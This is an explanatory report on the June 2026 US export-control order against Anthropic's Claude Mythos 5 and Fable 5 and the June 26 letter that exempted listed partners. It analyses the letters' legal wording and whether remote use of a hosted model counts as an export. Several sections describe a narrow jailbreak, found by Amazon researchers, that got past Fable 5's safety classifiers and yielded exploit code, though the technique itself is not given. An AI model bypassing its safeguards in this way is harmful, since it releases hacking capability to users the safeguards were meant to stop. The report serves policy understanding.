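# The June 2026 US Approval of Claude Mythos 5 for Trusted Partners

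## Background: the models, the shutdown and the partial return

Claude Mythos 5 is an AI model that the San Francisco company Anthropic reserves for vetted organizations because of its skill at hacking. Claude Fable 5 is a related model for the public. In a letter of June 12, 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a license from his department, and Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone. In a letter of June 26, Lutnick exempted a named list of American companies and government agencies from the requirement for Mythos 5, which allowed Anthropic to restore their access. Fable 5 remained off, and four days later Lutnick withdrew the requirement altogether. Most of what the public knows about the wording of these letters comes from copies that reporters saw.

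### One model, two versions

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let intruders in. This skill is as useful to attackers as to defenders, so the company decided not to sell the model to the public. Instead, through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organizations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before anyone else found them. At the launch Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

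In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) count 12 launch partners for Project Glasswing, all US technology or financial firms, and about 40 US software companies that joined after Anthropic had consulted US security agencies. On June 2, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organizations to the initial group of about 50. The new organizations were based in more than 15 countries and worked in fields such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. Anthropic also acknowledged that a general release of Mythos-level capabilities would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

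A week later, Anthropic judged that it had them. On June 9 it launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model but have different safeguards. The difference is chiefly in their safety classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor conversations and intervene when they detect risky requests or answers. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 runs with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

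So only the safeguards kept ordinary Fable 5 users from using the hacking ability of Mythos 5. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a specific behavior, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviors. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, but that the British government's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief testing window. Anthropic thought that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch them in time.

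### The order of June 12

Three days after the launch, neither model was available. The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards while testing it. Amazon notified Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about an unrelated matter, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

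Accounts of Friday differ. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull Fable 5. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 pm Eastern time that gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The models stayed up, and Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that evening. Lutnick required Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export of the two models (News Times 2026, reprinting a Bloomberg report) and threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance.

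The letter uses terms from export-control law. A license is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, to make a particular export. BIS defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a member of certain protected groups. The term also covers foreign governments and any company not incorporated or organized in the United States. The regulations treat "foreign national" as a synonym.

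Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, showing such technology to a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco counts as exporting it to Canada. Both of Lutnick's letters also mention reexports, which move an item from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change an item's user or use within a single foreign country.

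BIS often makes new requirements by publishing a rule and inviting comments, which takes time. It can avoid the delay with an is-informed letter, which immediately imposes a license requirement on a single company. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The June 12 letter was the first to control access to an AI model. It came ten days after President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary process for developers to show their most capable models to the government before release.

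Lutnick cited diversion, which means the passing of a controlled item to a user or use the government has not approved. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he relied in part on a regulation that lets BIS require a license where it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) names China and Russia among the countries of concern. Diversion is a legal category more than an explanation, and Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics about the danger.

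The order's literal wording left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The order took effect immediately, and even one foreign user inside the United States would have put the company in breach. Anthropic therefore cut off everyone, including its own foreign employees, and by about 10 pm Fable 5 was unavailable worldwide.

Lutnick's order covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but did not name the April model, Mythos Preview, which stayed available along with Anthropic's other models. Many Glasswing members could therefore keep using it to hunt for vulnerabilities through the second half of June. Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview, or somewhat stronger, in most cases, at less than half the price. Members who already had Mythos Preview therefore lost less than the public, which had never had it. The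 shutdown took away a cheaper upgrade that those members had been able to use for three days.

### Why the order came: two accounts

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the administration's account on X on June 13. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had reported a jailbreak of the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. "Dario refused," Sacks wrote, in a post that New Kerala (2026) quotes alongside Anthropic's reply. The administration then acted "reluctantly", he said, and wanted to lift the restriction as soon as Anthropic had fixed the problem. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) adds that Sacks thought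 Anthropic was inconsistent to keep its consumer product running, since it presents itself as putting safety first and had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In its June 12 statement, it described the jailbreak as narrow and said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. The company objected to recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users over such a finding, and said that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments." It also said it had worked with the US government and others to test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

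Anthropic and the administration both accept that the bypass worked, and neither disputes that Fable 5 was still running when the letter came. They disagree about how much the bypass mattered, which they judged by different standards. Anthropic asked what the jailbreak gave an attacker that other tools did not already give. Officials looked at the capabilities that the safeguards were meant to block. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats, because none of them surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. Someone who holds that view would not be very reassured that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 can spot the same flaws, because they are worried about what the next bypass might release.

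The public evidence favors Anthropic on the narrower question of what the Amazon researchers obtained. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30 after two weeks of review with the government and Amazon, disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the company's first statement had left out. It also reported that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including the small and inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defense, but it named the models, and Amazon and the government had the researchers' report and could check the results. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives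 and experts signed an open letter on June 14 asking for an end to the restrictions.

The complaint about Anthropic's conduct is harder to dismiss, because the company could have paused the model even though nobody could have retrained and tested a safeguard in 90 minutes. By the timeline from Anthropic's side, the company had almost four and a half hours between the 1 pm call and the letter. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause or a prompt move to fix the problem would have averted the episode. Whether that is true depends on how far the jailbreak was the real reason for the government's action.

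Several reports suggest that the jailbreak was not the government's only concern. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The Post also found that the growth of the Glasswing roster had damaged trust in Anthropic, since it included a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had asked the company several weeks earlier to cut off a global telecommunications company, which the source did not name, and that Anthropic had quickly done so. Semafor reported, according to Tom's Hardware, that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

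Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. Earlier in the year it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic is fighting in court. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth weakened that denial by publicly celebrating the order. This does not prove that the jailbreak was a pretext, but it makes it easier to understand why a report that many security experts found unremarkable led within about a day to an unprecedented order.

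### From the talks to July 1

Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met Commerce officials the next day. Herrera and Nolan report that the first round of talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place. According to press accounts, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can provide. By Thursday, June 18, the two sides were reportedly working on a deal to restore the models and write a joint framework for judging how dangerous a given jailbreak is.

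Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, came to lead the company's side of the talks. He met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei took a hands-off role that reduced friction, according to people familiar with the talks who spoke to Wingrove and Metz (2026) for *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Lutnick had addressed the June 12 letter to Amodei, but he addressed the June 26 letter to Brown. The arrangement was still in place in early September, when Lutnick introduced Brown to a room of G20 ministers. He told Axios that Anthropic was "back on the right side" (*Lutnick*, 2026).

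The second letter went out on the afternoon of Friday, June 26. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the first report of the letter, put the number of approved institutions at more than 100, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place for certain trusted partners to have Mythos 5. He did not explain what had changed, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) could not establish how Anthropic had met the government's concerns. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which is slightly strange but makes sense if the government was worried less about the model than about who could use it. On the same day, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved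 partners.

On Tuesday, June 30, Lutnick announced on X that BIS had evaluated the two models' current diversion risks and that the June 12 controls were "withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters describe a letter in which Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose a license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

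Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. As of June 30, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organizations under the June 26 approval. It no longer needed a license to give the model to anyone, but it was still working with the government on when the other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad, would regain access.

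## What the June 26 letter permitted

The June 26 letter made an exception to the license requirement in Lutnick's June 12 letter. The earlier letter required Anthropic to get a license before any export, reexport, in-country transfer or deemed export of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The license had to be "individually-validated", meaning BIS would have to approve Anthropic's own application.

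This requirement did not apply to an American using Mythos 5 in Ohio, but it may have applied to one using it from Paris if remote use counts as sending the model abroad, which is legally disputed.

On paper, this was a licensing requirement, not a ban. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic could apply through BIS's online portal, citing the letter in a field for additional information, and that the requirement would last until BIS revised or rescinded it in a later letter. But nobody outside the department knew what an application needed to succeed. On June 18, four members of the House asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to grant a license or rescind the requirement, and who in the administration would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).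 They wanted an answer by June 26. Lutnick sent Anthropic his second letter that day, and the passages reporters quoted from it contain no such criteria.

### The wording of the letter

Bloomberg published the June 12 letter on June 16, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, but no full copy of the June 26 letter appears to be public. Semafor quoted its main provisions. Axios and Bloomberg's Wingrove and Metz also saw it, and CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) says Reuters did too. The Washington Examiner obtained a copy and quoted a few more words in *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). The quotations agree with one another, but the unquoted parts may contain further conditions.

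Lutnick gave his reasons in general terms. He wrote that Anthropic had worked with the government to "address risks associated with the Covered Models", and that this had brought "significant progress". The company had also committed to working further with the government on standards and releases. The department had evaluated the "diversion risks", and Lutnick had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5.

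Lutnick found only that the safeguards were adequate for certain recipients, not that they were adequate in general or that Mythos 5 was safe. The quoted passages do not define "safeguards", so the word could refer to Anthropic's monitoring, the partners' own security or the choice of partners itself. It probably does not refer mainly to the classifiers that block dangerous requests, because Fable 5 has more of those and stayed under the full requirement. The risk of diversion depends on where a model ends up, so the government can reduce it by choosing the recipients, without any change to the model.

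In the letter's operative sentence, Lutnick lifted the license requirement for exports, reexports and in-country transfers of Mythos 5 to two groups: "entities identified in Annex A to this letter and their foreign national employees", and Anthropic's own foreign national employees. A parenthesis extended the exemption to deemed exports and reexports. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that this wording explicitly addresses foreigners who use the model inside the United States. Without it, a listed company could have disputed whether its visa holders in New York were covered.

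Under this sentence, permission depends on whether an organization is listed in Annex A, not on what it does. Anthropic said that the model could go back to "cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", and Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, wrote of "trusted" American cybersecurity firms, but these phrases describe the list and don't set conditions for access. A power company that defended its own grid received no permission from the letter if it was missing from Annex A, and a listed organization did not have to show that it belonged to any category.

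### Fable 5 and the reserved powers

Lutnick did not change the license requirement for Fable 5. He wrote that other requirements "remain in effect until further notice", so the model's status under the June 12 letter stayed the same. Semafor called the new letter "silent" on Fable 5, and the Washington Examiner reported that it did not mention the model. These descriptions are slightly too strong, because Lutnick referred to the Covered Models, a term that covers both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) also describes the letter's passage about risks as applying to both models.

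Customers of Fable 5 therefore gained nothing from the letter, whatever their standing with the government. One of them, Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, had sued on June 23 to overturn the June 12 order. Its Canadian employees would not have regained access to Fable 5 even if the company had been listed in Annex A.

Lutnick also kept the power to tighten or loosen the license requirements for either model if circumstances changed, a vague condition. He could add organizations to the list of approved entities or remove them "at any time".

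Lutnick probably did not need to write either power down. If he could impose the requirement by letter on a Friday evening, he could presumably change its exceptions the same way. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee that the June controls had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. Writing the powers down mainly served to warn Anthropic and its partners not to treat the exemption as permanent.

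The warning mattered most to the listed organizations. If Lutnick had removed a hospital from the list, Anthropic would immediately have needed a license to let the hospital's foreign staff use Mythos 5, perhaps while they were halfway through fixing a serious flaw. None of the quoted passages provides for notice, a wind-down period or an appeal. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) makes the same complaint about Lutnick's June 30 letter, and adds that it gave Anthropic's customers no direct protection. The June 26 letter gave them, if anything, less security, because Lutnick could remove an organization without claiming that anything had changed.

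### An exemption from a license requirement

Mayer Brown describes the letter as exempting certain partners and employees from a license requirement. News reports described it less exactly, as lifting a block, clearing the model or granting access to it.

Lutnick removed a legal obstacle that had stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos 5 to certain people. Being listed in Annex A did not entitle an organization to the model, and Anthropic could still refuse access, charge for it or attach its own terms. Partners also had to wait for Anthropic to restore their access, which its spokesperson said the company was doing "as quickly as possible".

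The letter granted an exemption, not a license. BIS issues a license in response to an application, and the license permits particular transfers. Lutnick presented his decision as the result of talks, and the quoted passages do not mention an application. The exemption also covered a class of people rather than named individuals. If a listed bank hired an engineer from Germany on June 29, Anthropic could let that engineer use Mythos 5 the same day without asking BIS again. A license that named the approved users would first have needed an amendment.

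Lutnick also made no finding in the published passages that the model was safe. A listed hospital could truthfully tell its board that the government had raised no export objection to its using Mythos 5, but not that the government had found the model harmless or that the hospital's own precautions had passed a test.

Finally, the letter was addressed to Anthropic about its own products rather than issued as a public rule, so OpenAI or Google could not rely on it for theirs. They could not learn much from it either, since Lutnick did not explain what had persuaded him. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that BIS increasingly uses such company-specific letters, and that they make its requirements more volatile. For example, the June letters took Anthropic from no requirement to a worldwide one, then to one with exceptions, and then back to none, in 18 days.

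### Why a list of organizations worked

In the passages reporters quoted, Lutnick did not explain why he exempted a list of organizations. The most likely reason is practical, but this is an inference from the two letters and Anthropic's account of the shutdown.

Anthropic had shut Americans out only because it could not tell them apart from foreign users. To restore access for trusted users, the government could have told Anthropic to check everyone's nationality. The company may have been preparing for this. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to say it might collect data on citizenship and nationality. But such checks are intrusive and slow to build, and a single mistake would have exposed the company to criminal penalties.

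An organization is much easier to identify than a user's nationality. Anthropic vetted the organizations that received Mythos models, so it presumably knew which one held each account. Americans in the United States had never needed a license, and once an organization was on the list, its foreign employees no longer needed one either. Anthropic could therefore check only whether a user worked at a listed organization, without asking about nationality.

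This also explains why the list of more than 100 companies and government agencies included some agencies that presumably employ only US citizens in the relevant jobs. Read literally, the June 12 order had never stopped Anthropic from serving those employees on American soil, so an exemption for the agencies' foreign staff added little or nothing. But listing the agencies in Annex A gave Anthropic written assurance that it could restore their access. The list was legally an exemption for foreigners, but in practice it became the list of everyone who got the model back.

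The letter also exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. Engineers who run, test and repair a model may need to work with its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Rozenshtein had warned soon after the shutdown that controls on the weights could bar some of the researchers needed to fix what worried the government. Anthropic would also have struggled to supply Mythos 5 to 100 organizations while keeping its foreign engineers away from it.

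The arrangement worked well for a listed organization's own employees and less well for its contractors, subsidiaries and customers. HSF Kramer mentions that multinational teams have trouble when their American members may use a tool but may not share it with foreign colleagues. Exempting employees solves this problem only for colleagues with the same employer.

### Eight cases

The exemption had legal effect for only four days, but a few examples show how broad it was. Suppose that Annex A contained a large bank incorporated in New York. Suppose also that the government is right that using Mythos 5 over the internet can count as an export, since otherwise most of the people in these examples would not have needed an exemption.

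A US citizen working for the bank in New York needed no license before or after June 26. For this employee, the letter changed only Anthropic's willingness to restore the account. If the employee logged in on a business trip to Singapore, that use could have counted as an export because of the location. It would probably have been exempt as an export to the bank, because the employee was working for it. But Lutnick's exemption for employees mentions only foreign nationals, so this depends on reading "entities" to include their American employees.

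The letter most clearly covered a German engineer working at the bank on a work visa. Letting the engineer use Mythos 5 in New York would have been a deemed export to Germany, and the letter exempted deemed exports to a listed entity's foreign national employees. The exemption also covered ordinary exports, so it seems to have allowed the engineer to use the model from Munich for a week. The engineer would have lost the exemption on leaving the bank.

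More surprisingly, the quoted wording doesn't distinguish between countries. A Chinese or Russian citizen employed by the bank was as exempt as a German one, even though, according to Reuters, Lutnick had justified the June 12 order by citing the risk of diversion to military intelligence users in China and Russia. Officials may have trusted listed employers to screen their staff, or an unpublished condition may have covered such cases.

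A Brazilian with a green card is not a foreign person under BIS's definition, so they did not need the exemption at the bank and would not have needed it at an unlisted company in the United States. Some summaries of the June 12 letter wrongly suggest otherwise by referring to "non-citizen" employees.

If the New York bank's London subsidiary is a separate company under English law, it is a foreign person in its own right, whatever the nationality of its owners. Its staff work for the subsidiary, not the bank. Whether the exemption covered them depends on whether Annex A named the subsidiary or included affiliates, and the annex is not public. If it named only the bank, the subsidiary probably still needed a license. A London branch with no separate legal existence would have had a much better claim to the exemption, because it is part of the bank.

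A Canadian contractor working for a bank is probably the most common of the doubtful cases, because banks often bring in outside specialists to test their defenses. Lutnick exempted "employees", and the quoted passages do not define the word. A self-employed Canadian who spent two weeks testing the bank's systems would not ordinarily be its employee, but one who had worked there full time for three years under the bank's direction would have a better argument for being one. A contractor employed by a security firm in Annex A was exempt through that firm. An American contractor working in the United States needed no exemption. A cautious bank would have asked Anthropic or BIS before giving a foreign contractor a login.

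The legal position differed most from the practical one for US citizens at unlisted hospitals. Neither letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving Mythos 5 to an American doctor or security analyst in Ohio. Axios reported that export controls remained in place for every organization the administration had not explicitly approved, but at an unlisted hospital this was true only of foreign staff. In principle, a hospital could have offered to limit the model to employees whose citizenship it had checked.

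In practice, the list excluded more people than its legal wording required, because Anthropic restored access only to those on it. The American at the hospital therefore did not get access. Anthropic's caution is understandable, since a single foreign colleague using the same account could have put the company in breach, and going beyond the list could have harmed delicate talks about Fable 5.

**A foreign researcher at Anthropic.** Lutnick expressly exempted Anthropic's foreign researchers, and Anthropic did not have to be in Annex A. But the exemption covered only Mythos 5. A French researcher could work on Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, but still needed a license for Fable 5, the public version whose safeguards had caused the original problem. Because the two share an underlying model, it is hard to say which one the researcher was using when testing a new Fable 5 classifier on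 that model. Researchers employed by a foreign subsidiary of Anthropic raise the same doubt as the bank's staff in London.

Reddie notes that companies build their own products on models like Anthropic's. If an American security firm listed in Annex A had sold a service that let a Japanese manufacturer query Mythos 5, the exemption would not have covered the manufacturer, which was neither listed itself nor an employee of anyone who was. Anthropic could supply the firm freely, but the firm's place on the list did not extend to its customers.

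It is less clear who would have been breaking the rules. Lutnick imposed the license requirement by a letter to Anthropic, and an is-informed letter binds the company that receives it. The security firm might have argued that the requirement did not apply to it, while Anthropic might have been in breach if it knowingly let the service run. Much would also depend on what the customer received. If the firm used Mythos 5 in its own offices to find a flaw and then sent the manufacturer a repaired version of its software, the manufacturer never had access to the model. Lutnick's requirement applied to the models by name, so a sensible reading would exclude the repaired software, and a program meant to fix the world's software could hardly work if each repair needed a license.

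## Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

Lutnick's exemption had legal force only if Anthropic had needed a license, and no court has decided whether it did. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are hosted models, meaning they run on servers Anthropic controls. Customers send requests over the internet and receive answers, but never a copy of the model. Lutnick treated this exchange as an export whenever the customer was a foreign person. Bloomberg Law, in *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), called the order an "unprecedented use of export control laws."

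The provisions Lutnick cited and the terms he used imply an argument with three premises:

1. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are items subject to the export regulations.
2. Letting a foreign person use one of them over the internet exports it, or releases it in a way that counts as an export.
3. BIS may require a license for such exports by writing to a single company.

If all of this is true, Anthropic needed a license for every foreign user whom Lutnick had not exempted. The claim about use is the weakest part of the argument, and the exemption for the organizations in Annex A depends almost entirely on it.

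### Whether a model is a controlled item

The export regulations cover commodities, software and technology. They define "technology" as only the information needed to develop, produce or use another item. The blueprints for a jet engine, for example, are technology because an engineer needs them to build the engine. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not identify anything that people need Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to build or use. The definition includes the word "models", but it has since at least 1996, long before anyone had AI models like these in mind.

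The government has a better case for a model's weights. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a control on the weights of certain advanced models whose developers keep them private, as part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration never enforced the rule. BIS formally repealed it in November 2026 and deleted the entry for model weights from its control list, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Even the Biden rule covered only weights. Mayer Brown thinks Lutnick's letter was the first time Commerce had treated a model itself as controlled technology.

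The lack of a list entry for whole models did not invalidate the June 12 order, because BIS can send an is-informed letter about any item subject to the regulations, listed or not. Anthropic might still have relied on the exemption for software that a company has already disseminated widely, which the Harvard Law Review essay calls "a plausible out" for the company. The exemption would have suited Fable 5, which Anthropic offered to the general public, much better than Mythos 5. It also conflicts with Anthropic's best argument, that users never receive the model, because that would mean Anthropic has hardly disseminated it.

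### What a foreign user receives

Under the regulations, Anthropic could export a model by sending it out of the United States or by releasing it to a foreign person inside the country, which is called a deemed export. If a German engineer who works for a New York bank uses Mythos 5 from Munich, the government has to show that Anthropic sent the model to Germany, whereas if the engineer uses it in New York, the government has to show that Anthropic released it to the engineer.

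Releasing technology means revealing it. The Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that a brief look at an item does not necessarily count as a release. Being able to access a technology does not count either, because nobody has yet learned how it works. A foreign visitor who walks past a machine on a factory tour has not received its design. The engineer at the bank learns even less about Mythos 5, since its weights, architecture and source code never appear on the screen.

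The rule on deemed exports also covers source code, which programmers write and read, but expressly excludes object code, which computers run. An American company can therefore let a foreign employee in the United States run a program without making a deemed export. If a court classed Mythos 5 as software, this exclusion would probably cover its users in New York, because they run the program without reading its source code. The government therefore needs the model to be classed as technology, and must then identify what that technology is for.

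BIS's own advice about cloud computing is the main obstacle to treating foreign use of a hosted model as an export. BIS concluded in 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It has also said that a company does not export software by hosting it on an American server for people abroad to use, provided they cannot download it and do not receive any code, license key or controlled technology. Anthropic's foreign customers fit this description quite well. Mayer Brown notes that three advisory opinions to this effect were still on BIS's website in June, and that companies widely rely on them.

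The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since passed up a chance to turn Lutnick's view into a general rule. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, deals with Chinese and certain other companies that rent advanced chips in foreign data centers. It requires a license for moving the chips themselves if the exporter knows they will go to a data center that supplies such companies with a lot of computing power, but it does not declare the renting to be an export. Wiley concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position without entirely overturning it. The rule is about chips, so it is only indirect evidence about models, and Morrison Foerster warns that BIS made some contestable assertions in it about the legality of past arrangements. Still, if BIS had thought remote use was already an export, it could have written a much simpler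 rule.

Anthropic's foreign researchers are in a different position from its customers. Rozenshtein thinks weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself and anyone with enough computing power can use them to run a copy of the model. Giving a French researcher in San Francisco direct access to the weights is probably a release of technology. If using a hosted model is not an export, the June 26 letter lifted a real license requirement for almost nobody except those researchers.

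### Dangerous answers and copied models

Remote use can still be an export if the user receives controlled technology. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) notes that remote access to such technology can count as an export to the destination country. For example, an engineer in Shanghai who opens controlled blueprints on a server in Texas has received them in China.

Rozenshtein uses a similar idea to give the government its best defense. Suppose a user asks Mythos 5 for a program that can break into a power company's network, and gets one that works. The answer may be "information necessary" to develop or use cyberattack software that the regulations cover. The government would then not need to show that the user received the model, because the user clearly received the answer.

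The Harvard Law Review essay replies that Lutnick's order was about the models, not their answers. He required a license for the two models by name, without mentioning outputs or specifying which controlled items they might help someone build. He also required the license before any answer existed, when the user had only potential access to one.

The theory also covers less than the June 12 order did. A Canadian developer who asks Fable 5 to tidy up a contract template receives nothing that export law controls, but the order applied to that developer too. Rozenshtein accepts that a ban on all foreign use needs a further, preventive justification, namely that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block dangerous answers. Anthropic disputed this for Fable 5 but could not have done so for Mythos 5, which ran without the cybersecurity safeguards by design, so the theory fits Mythos 5 better.

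If dangerous answers are controlled technology, the answers that organizations in Annex A received would still be subject to the ordinary export rules, because Lutnick had exempted only the transfer of the model. An American security firm that emailed a working exploit from Mythos 5 to a client in Japan might have needed a license even after June 26.

Commerce could also argue that each answer from Mythos 5 may transfer a little of the model. A laboratory that collects enough answers can copy some of Mythos 5's abilities by training its own model on them, which is called distillation. Anthropic would find this argument awkward to dismiss, since it has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extract capabilities from its models this way.

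The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from object code. Engineers can do the latter with a lot of effort, but the regulations still do not treat giving someone object code as a deemed export. The comparison is helpful but not decisive, because distillation may be much more practical. A more basic problem with the distillation argument is that distillation takes a massive number of questions. That could justify a limit on bulk use or a license for customers who send millions of requests, but it is a poor reason to treat one question from a nurse in Toronto as an export.

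### The provisions Lutnick cited

Even if foreign use is an export, BIS needs legal authority to require a license for it. Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, addresses diversion to military intelligence in certain foreign countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the export regulations.

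Commentators who wrote before Bloomberg published the letter on June 16 had to guess its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identified the right statute but described a different power, which Commerce uses to require licenses for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Rozenshtein's article came out on June 15, so when he called the legal authority "plausible", he was judging export law in general rather than these two provisions. Even so, he thought it "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export.

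The rule on military intelligence applies to a short list of countries, but Lutnick used it to restrict every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown calls this "without precedent". The best defense of this is that diversion often happens through intermediaries. A Chinese intelligence agency could open an account in Canada, and Anthropic had no reliable way to find out who was behind it. Mayer Brown also grants that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for seeing a risk. But nearly any product can pass through a third country, so if that possibility were enough, BIS could turn every country-specific rule into a worldwide one. The defense is also hard to reconcile with the June 26 exemption, whose published wording covered even the Chinese and Russian employees of listed companies.

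The provision on emerging technology suits a worldwide order better, but it raises a procedural question. In their June 18 letter, the four House members asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that, as they read the statute, is required before it identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo). If it had not, they asked what entitled it to skip that process. They also asked for the factual basis of the finding about military intelligence, and whether other public models had the same capability.

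Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, gave a partial answer in July at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing. He said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global). When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. He added that is-informed letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications.

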